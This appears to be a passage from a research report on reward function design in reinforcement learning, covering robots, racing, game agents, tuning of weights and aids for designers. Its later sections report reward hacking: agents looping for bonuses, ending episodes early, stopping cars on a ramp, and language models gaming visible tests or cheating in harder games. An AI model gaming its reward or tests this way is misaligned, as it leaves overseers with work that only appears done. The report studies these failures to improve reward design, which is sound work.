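Later rewards for robot hands have had more terms. *AnyRotate* (2024), which rotates objects about a chosen axis, has ten weighted terms, including one for torque and one for the pose of the hand. Its designers added the stability terms to make the movement look natural and to help it transfer to the real robot. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) has twelve terms, and its reward favors stable, human-like rotation over speed. Dactyl learned to turn a block without these extra terms, but the later tasks differ from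 Dactyl's, so the longer rewards may partly reflect harder problems.

### Racing drones and cars

Races are judged by lap time, but lap time is a poor reward for an agent that can't yet finish a lap, so designers reward progress. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses distance along the path as a stand-in for lap time. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) rewards a drone for getting closer to the center of the next gate, penalizes collisions and adds a bonus for flying until the episode ends.

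The progress reward for a lap adds up to the length of the course, so a slow lap earns as much as a fast one. A time limit makes speed worthwhile, because in a 30-second episode a drone that averages 20 m/s covers 600 meters and one that averages 10 m/s covers 300. Discounting also rewards speed, because distance gained sooner counts for more. Putting the progress term into the exact potential-based form would remove the incentive to hurry, since the total would then depend only on where the drone started.

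Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, has a reward with four parts:

r = progress + camera view + smooth commands − crash

The camera part is largest when the camera points at the next gate. The command part penalizes fast rotation and abrupt changes. According to *MonoRace* (2026), Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races in 2022, reaching peak speeds of about 22 m/s.

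The camera term makes up for how Swift is divided. Separate components use the camera image to find the gates and estimate the drone's position, and the policy receives this estimate instead of the image. The estimate gets worse when the camera points away from the gates, but a policy trained on accurate positions in simulation has no way to learn this. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, trained a policy directly on images, and it learned to point the camera toward the gates without a camera term. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which also learns from images, leaves the term out too. However, the drone in *Dream to Fly* reached only 9 m/s and flew with computer-generated images, so the result doesn't show that a drone could fly at Swift's speed without the term.

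*SkyDreamer*'s reward has three terms, for progress, rotation and passing near the center of a gate. Its designers also used the termination rule to teach the drone to climb before it accelerates forward, by shaping the zone that counts as a collision. They did this because the real drone starts on a podium, and the simulator doesn't model the forces from touching it.

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020), a reward based on progress along the course was enough to beat the best lap time among more than 50,000 human players of a realistic car-racing game. That agent drove alone against the clock. Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI introduced in 2022, races against other cars and has eight reward components. One is progress and another is a bonus for overtaking. The other six are penalties:

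- leaving the track
- touching a wall
- letting the tires slip
- any collision
- hitting a car from behind
- a collision that counts as unsporting

Sophy can outperform the best human drivers, as *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) notes.

The three collision penalties overlap because racing etiquette is hard to write as code. A simulator can easily detect that two cars touched, but blame is harder to determine because it depends on which car was ahead at the corner, when each driver braked and how much room each one left. Human stewards disagree about such cases.

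Suppose an overtaking move is worth 10 points and ends in contact 20% of the time. With a penalty of 40 for any contact, the move is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average, so the agent attempts it. With a penalty of 60, it is worth −2, and the agent stays behind. If the other driver causes half of those contacts, the heavier penalty deters the agent partly because of other drivers' mistakes. Penalizing only the contacts the agent causes would fix this, but the designers would need a rule for assigning blame, and the agent could learn to exploit any gap in it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined the reward gradually.

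### Soccer players with fragile knees

Google DeepMind trained humanoid robots 51 cm tall to play one-against-one soccer. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list eight terms for the final agent:

| Term | Points per time step |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 |
| Conceding a goal | −1,000 |
| Speed toward the ball | 0.05 per m/s |
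| Forward speed | 0.1 per m/s |
| Moving toward an opponent less than 1 m away | Up to −1 |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the penalty area | −0.5 |
| Standing upright | Up to 0.02 |
| Torque at the knees | −0.01 per unit |

Discounting reduces the influence of the goal reward, which seems to outweigh every other term. The robot acts 40 times per second with γ = 0.99, so a goal 13 seconds away is worth only about 5 points, the same as walking forward at 0.5 m/s indefinitely. The forward-speed term therefore guides a robot far from the ball at least as strongly as the goal reward does.

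This fits the results of removing the forward-speed term. In an early stage of training, the agent practiced scoring against an opponent that simply fell over, and without that term it didn't learn at all. Removing the term for speed toward the ball only slowed the start of learning, and the agent ended up slightly better. In the full game, removing the term for speed toward the ball made the agent slightly worse. The team didn't test the other terms because it considered them necessary either to define the task or to get the controller onto a real robot.

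The designers added two of the terms to address problems with the real robots. Hard kicks and energetic walking broke gears in the knees, so they penalized knee torque. The robots also leaned forward to walk faster, which worked in simulation but made the real ones fall, so the designers rewarded an upright posture. They set the weights through an extensive automated search.

When the team trained the soccer agent from scratch with the shaped reward, it learned to get up and then stood still. The reward weights may explain this. A robot walking toward the ball at 0.5 m/s gets 0.075 more points per step than one standing still, but a fall that lasts one second loses it about 21 points. Making up for that takes about seven seconds of walking, so a beginner that falls more often than that gets more reward by standing still. When the team rewarded only goals, the agent learned to score, but by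 rolling along the ground and knocking the ball in with a leg.

The team solved this by training in stages rather than by changing the reward. They first trained two separate skills, scoring and getting up. For getting up, they rewarded the robot for matching poses from the manufacturer's hand-written routine. They then trained a single agent to imitate whichever skill suited the moment, until it performed well enough to learn on its own. The finished robot walked 181% faster than the manufacturer's scripted controller and took 63% less time to get up. On the real pitch, it got up and scored within ten seconds in 29 of 50 attempts.

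### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a mobile game similar to Dota 2. Tencent first built an agent for its one-against-one mode, and Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modeled the reward on OpenAI Five's. It has eight terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Health of towers and the base | 10 |
| Health of the hero | 2 |
| Mana | 0.8 |
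| Last hit on an enemy unit | 0.5 |
| Gold gained | 0.008 |
| Experience gained | 0.008 |
| Killing the enemy hero | −0.5 |
| Death of the hero | −1 |

The weight for a kill is negative, as in OpenAI Five's reward. Winning has no separate term, but the first term covers destroying the enemy's base, which wins the game. With Ye and colleagues' discount, a reward loses half its value every 46 seconds. Games against professionals lasted about seven minutes, so at the start of a game the final blow to the base counts for about 0.2% of its full value. The agent therefore has to learn its opening almost entirely from the other terms.

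The agent won 15 of 16 games against five professionals and 2,096 of 2,100 against members of the public. The designers also built their knowledge into an action mask, a set of rules that stops the network from choosing impossible or pointless moves, such as walking into an obstacle. Adding the mask to a basic version of the agent cut its training from 80 hours to 65 but didn't make it noticeably stronger.

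The five-against-five agent in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has 17 reward terms. Some cover gold and kills, and others cover things as specific as exposing an invisible enemy or doing nothing. The designers used expert knowledge of the game to sort the terms into five groups: gathering resources, kills and related events, damage, attacking buildings, and winning. The network predicts the future reward from each group separately, which improved its play. The designers didn't report removing individual terms, so it isn't clear how many of the 17 the agent needed.

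The researchers put at least as much work into the curriculum. The agent had to play 40 different heroes, and training on random teams from the start had still not converged after 480 hours. The researchers instead trained several smaller networks on fixed teams, which they balanced using win rates from human games, and then merged the networks into one. This took 336 hours. The resulting agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of about 642,000 matches against top-ranked players.

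### Capture the Flag: weights that evolve

DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams explore a maze from a first-person view. A player scores by taking the flag from the enemy's base and carrying it home, and can "tag" opponents to send them back to their own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a second learning process to set the weights of the reward terms.

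The agent's reward depends on 13 game events. The designers decided whether each event was good or bad, but left its size open.

| Event | Sign | Points in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent picks up a flag, returns one, or tags an opponent without one | + | 1 each |
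| A teammate picks up or returns a flag | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | − | 0 |

Training then works on two levels. On the inner level, each of 30 agents learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its own weighted sum of events. The initial weights are random, with sizes between 0.1 and 10. On the outer level, the 30 agents compete in a kind of evolution called population-based training:

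1. The agents play with and against each other, and the system estimates from the results how likely each one is to beat another.
2. At intervals, it compares pairs of agents. If the estimated chance of winning passes a set threshold, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, reward weights and training settings.
3. Each copied weight or setting then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.
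4. The changed agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

Agents with useful weights win more often, so their weights spread. The outer level uses only wins and losses, while the inner level gets frequent feedback. This applies Singh and colleagues' idea of searching for the reward that makes a particular learner succeed.

The best weights changed as the agents improved. At first, picking up the enemy's flag earned a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Agents also defended their base more often toward the end. The original game's points include no penalty for conceding, so a designer who used them would have left that penalty out.

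Jaderberg and colleagues compared several versions. Agents that received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss learned nothing. Agents with the original game's points improved but stopped short of strong human players, while the full system surpassed them. The effect of the evolved weights is easiest to isolate in a side test, in which two copies of an agent collected flags without opponents:

| Version | Flags per game |
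|---|---|
| Original points, playing only against itself | 9 |
| Original points, with a population | 14 |
| Evolved weights, with a population | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

The second and third versions differ only in the reward, so the evolved weights account for the rise from 14 to 23. None of the agents had trained on this test, and it measures navigation and teamwork more than fighting.

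The failure of the agents trained on wins alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents acted 15 times per second with γ = 0.99, which reduces the value of a result one minute away to about a ten-thousandth. For most of a five-minute game, the discounted value of a win was therefore close to zero. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, which did learn from wins alone, had a horizon of an hour.

### The systems side by side

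| System | Reward terms | Who set the weights | Other hand-coded parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1 | Nobody needed to | Game rules, used for search | Stronger than leading programs in three games |
| Dactyl | 3 | Designers | Randomized simulation | Median of 13 targets in a row on a real hand |
| Swift | 4 | Designers | Separate vision and position estimates | Beat champion drone pilots |
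| Gran Turismo Sophy | 8 | Reinforcement learning experts and game designers | Practice scenarios for racing skills | Outperformed the best human drivers |
| Soccer humanoids | 8 | Automated search | Scripted poses for getting up, two-stage training | Walked 181% faster than a scripted controller |
| Honor of Kings, one-against-one | 8 | Designers, following OpenAI Five | Action mask | Won 15 of 16 games against professionals |
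| Honor of Kings, five-against-five | 17 | Designers, with expert advice | Action mask, curriculum | Won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams |
| Capture the Flag | 13 | Population-based training | Signs of the events, matching of opponents | Beat strong human players |

### Why are some rewards longer than others?

The length of a task may help to explain why designers add reward terms beyond the outcome, but it doesn't explain how many they add. A game of Go takes about 150 decisions, and its agent has one reward term. A Capture the Flag game takes 4,500 decisions and has 13 terms, while a one-against-one game of Honor of Kings takes about 9,000 and has 8. AlphaStar's games also last thousands of actions, but its main reward was just the result, and human games supplied the guidance. Length also can't explain why Dactyl has three terms and *AnyRotate* has ten.

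Whether a task has a single measure of progress explains more. Distance along the track in a race, or the remaining angle for a robot hand, captures nearly everything about how well the agent is doing, so one term can replace a long list. Honor of Kings has no such measure. A team can be ahead in gold and behind in towers, so designers reward many partial signs of success and must decide how to weight them. Go has no simple progress measure either, but AlphaZero needed only one term because self-play produced plenty of wins and search identified good moves.

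Most of the remaining terms specify how an agent should behave while pursuing its goal, and they are the main reason rewards for robots and racing cars are long. Six of Sophy's eight components are penalties for how it drives. The earlier Gran Turismo agent, which raced without other cars, could rely on progress along the course. Half of the soccer robots' terms concern posture, knee torque, fouls, or staying upright and in bounds. The designers included these terms because they wanted a robot that walks, and the agent that rolled to the ball had found a way to score without walking. Nearly all 17 terms for Honor of Kings and all 13 for Capture the Flag concern success, since it rarely matters if a video game character moves awkwardly. Rewards for strategy games are long mostly because progress is hard to measure.

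## How are the weights tuned, and how do they go wrong?

Designers usually set the weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch how the agent behaves, adjust the weights and train again. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way. The amount of work varies widely. OpenAI Five's weights changed little after the first version, while ANYmal's reward took about two days for walking and a week for fall recovery.

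Each round of tuning needs a new training run. The best value of each weight also depends on the others, so designers can't perfect one weight and then move on to the next.

### How one weight changes which behavior is best

*Rewarded soups* (2023) gives a common form of reward for simulated walking robots and notes that its penalty weight, α, is hard to set:

reward = velocity − α × (sum of squared actions)

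Suppose a humanoid can run, walk or stand still.

| Behavior | Velocity | Squared actions | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Walk | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running earns the most reward when α is below 0.625, walking when α is between 0.625 and 1.25, and standing still when α is above 1.25. The best choice changes even though the gaits themselves stay the same. A designer who raises α from 0.3 to 0.6 may therefore see little effect, and then see the agent switch from running to walking at 0.65.

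Other terms move these thresholds. Suppose the designer has settled on α = 0.55, which produces running, and now wants softer landings. A new penalty for foot impact lowers the reward for running by 0.3 and for walking by 0.1. Running now scores 0.38 and walking 0.46, so the robot stops running. To restore running, the designer has to lower α.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. With ten weights and only three candidate values for each, it would take 59,049 training runs.

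### Eight checks on rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and examines ten of them in detail. It presents eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward, most of which don't require training an agent.

| Check | Warning sign | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
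| Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | The worse of two drives earns more | 7 of 9 rewards gave more for a crash than for staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even with frequent crashes | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes | The reward encourages a bad habit seen in training | A racing car always tried to return to the middle of the track |
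| Missing attributes | A result that matters has no term | Passenger comfort, for example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result | Collisions and repair costs, for example |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward to help the agent learn | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or termination rule | 9 of 10 papers |

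A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, but failing any of the last four is only a reason to look more closely.

The shaping terms encouraged habits such as staying near the center of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight papers that used shaping. None of them separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it could change the best policy.

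The second check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The parked car should score higher, but it is easy to write a reward that favors the crash. If a car earns 1 point per meter and loses 100 for a collision, crashing halfway through a one-kilometer trip earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while staying parked earns 0.

The third check calculates how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more than driving. Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50. Driving breaks even with five successful trips for each crash, or one crash per 55 km. To raise the break-even point to one crash per 100,000 km, the designer would have to set the total for a crashed trip at about −100,000. Knox and colleagues estimate that even under the most cautious of the nine rewards,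 a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still earn more by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. An agent early in training crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty from a small value to its true value as the agent improves.

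"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers it reviewed. It suggests that trial and error may be the reason, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. The paper objects to trial and error because it fits the reward to whatever algorithm and training time the designer happened to use. It accepts the method for shaping terms that designers keep separate from the true objective, and for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

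### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works well with one learning algorithm also works well with others. They used Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water, where the task metric is time without hunger. A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number, discarded the obviously wrong rewards, and kept 5,196.

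For each reward, they trained ten agents with a simple algorithm called Q-learning and added up the task metric over all of training. They then changed one setting, trained new agents and compared the two rankings of the rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| What changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
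| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate (the size of each update) from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at the first setting, it has only about a 53% chance of beating it at the second. Averages over ten agents are noisy, which lowers the agreement, but noise doesn't explain the largest differences. When Booth and colleagues retested one reward 1,000 times at each setting, its average score was about 13,000 at γ = 0.99 and 94,000 at γ = 0.8.

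Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Across 107 rewards written by people, four of the six comparisons between algorithms gave a tau within 0.1 of zero, and the highest was 0.25. One reward averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

These results also complicate ablations. If designers tune the reward with a component in place, removing that component may lower performance partly because the reward no longer suits the agent. The drop then overstates how much the component matters.

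### How experts misjudge what a reward encourages

In the second part of their study, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to design a reward for the same task. Most were PhD students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning in some depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents placed in the top ten received a $10 bonus. The first 12 struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4-by-4 grid.

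Participants tried about four rewards each. All but one participant added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone. The correct policy maximized 25 of the 30 final rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners, so 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that didn't encode the task in every layout.

Booth and colleagues also found the same overfitting in this study as in the computer experiments. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward participants had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One person's early reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the final one scored 1,031.

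Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a number to match. This natural approach produced many of the invalid rewards. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers seem sensible.

Adding up the reward over a round trip shows why. On the smaller grid, food and water can be nine steps apart. An agent that walks to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 if it doesn't get thirsty. It then eats for about ten steps, which earns 10, and walks back hungry and thirsty, which loses 9. The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps. Drinking for the same 28 steps earns up to 8.4, or about 4.8 if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time. When the food is only three steps away, the trip earns 7.9 in 16 steps and drinking earns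 at most 4.8. Testing the reward only on maps where food and water are close together can therefore miss the problem.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. The study covered one small task and gave people only an hour. But the mistake doesn't depend on the size of the task, and adding up rewards by hand is harder with 15 terms than with four numbers.

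### Raising the penalties gradually

Regularization terms are particularly hard to weight because an untrained agent moves badly and incurs large penalties before it learns to get any reward. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore used a penalty curriculum for the ANYmal robot, multiplying the penalties by a factor that grew during training.

A fixed schedule can raise the penalties before the agent is ready. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hold My Beer*, instead tied the penalties to how long the robot stayed up. They trained a humanoid to walk while holding a cup steady, using a system called SoFTA. It multiplies every negative term by a factor that starts at 0.5 and follows three rules:

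- If episodes last less than 0.4 seconds, multiply the factor by 0.9999.
- If they last more than 2.1 seconds, multiply it by 1.0001.
- Never let it exceed 1.

The penalties grow only while the robot is performing well, and they shrink if it starts falling quickly. The factor that scales them takes about 6,900 increases to go from 0.5 to 1. Once it reaches 1, the robot trains on the full reward, so the smaller early penalties no longer affect which policy is best.

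SoFTA trains separate agents for the robot's upper and lower body, each with its own reward. When a single agent controlled the whole body, the reward terms for walking conflicted with those for keeping the hand steady. With separate agents, the lower-body agent can't improve its score by giving up walking to keep the hand still. Li and colleagues found that hand accelerations were two to five times smaller with SoFTA than with the methods they compared it to. However, the upper-body agent also acted twice as often as the lower-body one, so the separate rewards don't account for all of the improvement.

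### Rewarding only changes in posture

Potential-based shaping can make the choice of weights less critical. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run at up to about 3.5 m/s. Their reward had eight terms for following commands, saving effort and staying within limits, plus three shaping terms for an upright body, a height of 0.6 m and well-aligned legs. One version added the shaping terms directly to the reward at every step, and another added only the changes in them.

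With tuned weights, the potential-based and direct versions of the shaping terms performed about equally well. Jeon and colleagues also varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based terms worked across most of this range, but the direct terms did not, because at high weights the robot pursued them at the expense of running. The term for an upright body did the most harm, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways.

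The weights explain this. Perfect tracking of the commanded velocity adds 10 points per step. The direct term for an upright body adds up to 5 per step, and multiplying its weight by ten raises that to 50, enough to dominate the reward. The potential-based term has a weight of 1 and adds at most 1 point in total when the robot goes from a very bad posture to a perfect one. Multiplying its weight by ten raises that total to 10, the same as one step of perfect velocity tracking.

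Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping terms because training was unstable with it. This departs from the form in the theorem, so it technically gives up the guarantee. As in OpenAI Five's reward function, the omission gives the agent a small bonus at every step for being in a good state. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is 1% of the potential, or at most 0.1 points per step even at ten times the normal weight.

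With the direct height term, the robot ran with its body at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the target. With the potential-based term, the average was 0.639 m. The extra height is acceptable if the target is only meant to guide learning, but not if the robot has to fit under a table.

### Scoring a reward before training on it

Another aid lets designers test weights without training an agent each time. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. The person compares recordings of good and bad behavior, and the designer checks whether the reward gives the better recording of each pair a higher total. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

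(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The coefficient is 1 when the reward's ranking matches people's ranking on every pair of options and −1 when it differs on every pair. Suppose a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on 10% of trips earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky car) form six pairs, and the two rankings match on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

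Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in 2025 with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for the task with food and water. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficient. They seemed to decide faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the timing left out the work of ranking the recordings.

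Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than setting weights from scratch. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All 11 saw 15 pairs of recordings, an expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward their weights gave each recording. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

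| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Landings on the target | 20% | 63% |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. With so few people, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed on the target every time, so even the better group fell well short of what is possible with eight weights. A reward that ranks recordings correctly can still be hard to learn from, and the coefficient does not measure that difficulty.

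Since 44 adjustments is still a lot of work, Muslimani and colleagues also used a standard optimizer to find weights that increase a smooth version of the coefficient. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the resulting weights landed on the target 70% of the time. They then used the same method to produce different driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the standard overtaking weight and collision penalty were both 0.5. Examples of aggressive driving produced an overtaking weight of 2.7 and almost no collision penalty, while examples of timid driving produced an overtaking weight of zero and a collision penalty of 2.4. The aggressive agents overtook more than the timid ones but also crashed more and spent much more time off the track.

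### Three ways to earn reward without doing the task

In reward hacking, an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the agent exploits a gap or bug in the environment, because each needs a different fix. Three kinds of flaw are especially relevant to rewards with many terms.

An agent may **collect a bonus in loops**, returning to the same place again and again to earn a progress reward or event bonus. The bicycle that rode in circles is one example. Another well-known one is a boat in a racing game that circled in place to collect points instead of winning the race. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions the boat as a case of reward hacking.

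An agent that expects to lose points at every step does better to fail quickly and end the episode. Li and colleagues saw something close to this when one agent controlled the whole humanoid. The robot did not reliably stay on its feet if the penalty for shaking the hand was too dominant. Their weights show how such an incentive can arise. A hand acceleration of 5 m/s², typical of the robot's built-in controller when it steps in place, loses the agent 2.5 points per step. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this penalty adds up to 250 points if it continues forever, while the upper-body reward subtracts only 100 for ending the episode. Other reward terms can offset this, but a robot that does everything badly earns little from them. Designers can counter the incentive by reducing the penalties early in training, increasing the penalty for failing, or adding enough reward for staying up.

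**An agent can satisfy the reward terms with a motion the designer would reject.** When Jeon and colleagues trained their humanoid without shaping terms, it ran with its legs turned inward. They think this made the robot more stable from side to side, which helped it avoid falling early in training. It kept running this way later in training, when the inward legs made it fall in fast turns. This policy earned slightly more of the basic reward than the one with direct shaping terms, so a designer who looked only at the learning curves would have missed the problem. The designers added a term for leg alignment, and such fixes are one way that reward functions grow longer.

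An agent can also earn reward by doing nothing, as when a robot told to walk slowly stands still. Knox and colleagues suggest a general test for suspicious behavior. The designer takes a recording of the behavior, changes it just enough to remove the bad habit, and compares the total reward for the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole, and further training is unlikely to remove the habit.

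### Do stronger agents exploit a bad reward more?

A flawed reward may seem harmless because the agent isn't good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards. The tasks were controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they defined a "true" reward, which the agents never received. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the network grew.

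| Flaw | Example | Cases | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of average commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did less harm than measuring the wrong thing, but nine cases are too few for a firm rule. Pan and colleagues also made agents stronger in ways other than enlarging their networks. In Riverraid, a reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement seemed harmless as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

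In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In the traffic task, for example, the agent controlled some cars on a ramp that joined a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 then travel at 22 m/s, the average speed is 22 m/s. If it stops and the others travel at 25 m/s, the average is 23.8 m/s, even though the stopped car never joins the highway.

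Such sudden changes are hard to predict from the behavior of smaller agents. The flawed and true rewards were also positively correlated in most cases, so checking for a correlation is not enough to rule out a flaw. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

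Some of the results depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, which they were rewarded for doing, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment. A designer who cared mainly about health might prefer the larger network.

Most of the later evidence comes from language models, which usually earn reward for passing tests or winning games rather than for maximizing a long weighted sum. Some of it conflicts with the earlier evidence. In *SpecBench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, strong and weak models did about equally well on the tests they could see, but weak models did much worse on hidden tests. The gap shrank as general ability rose but never reached zero. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026)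 reports that in one programming environment, hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

Task difficulty may help reconcile these findings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games, and most of them cheated more as the games got harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) directly changed how much models gained from honest work by limiting how many correct solutions could count toward each training update. The models went back to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

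A more capable agent is better both at finding exploits and at doing the task properly. In a programming task, a correct program also passes the visible tests, so a strong model loses no reward by writing one. In the traffic task, merging properly always earned less than stopping, so extra ability could only make the behavior worse. A reward with many terms can create either situation, depending on whether the behavior the designer wants also earns the highest total.

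*SimHack* (2026) learns from earlier training runs to estimate when reward hacking will begin in a new one. Its predictions carried over to different model sizes, learning rates and orderings of the training data. It is designed to compare the risk of different training set-ups, not to reproduce every detail of a run.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Most of these remedies are meant to improve the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which instead changes how the agent interprets the reward. The agent treats the written weights as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind.

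The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If w* stands for the true weights and w for the written ones, the probability that a designer writes w is proportional to

exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment by an agent that follows w)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then assigns a probability to each possible set of true weights, given the written ones.

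Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalize it, but 5% of the test map is lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot considers what other weights the designer might have meant. A weight of −10, 0 or +10 for lava would have produced the same route on the training map, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which one the designer intended. It then plans for the worst of the likely weights and goes around the lava.

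The approach also helped when two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. The robot still avoided lava when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

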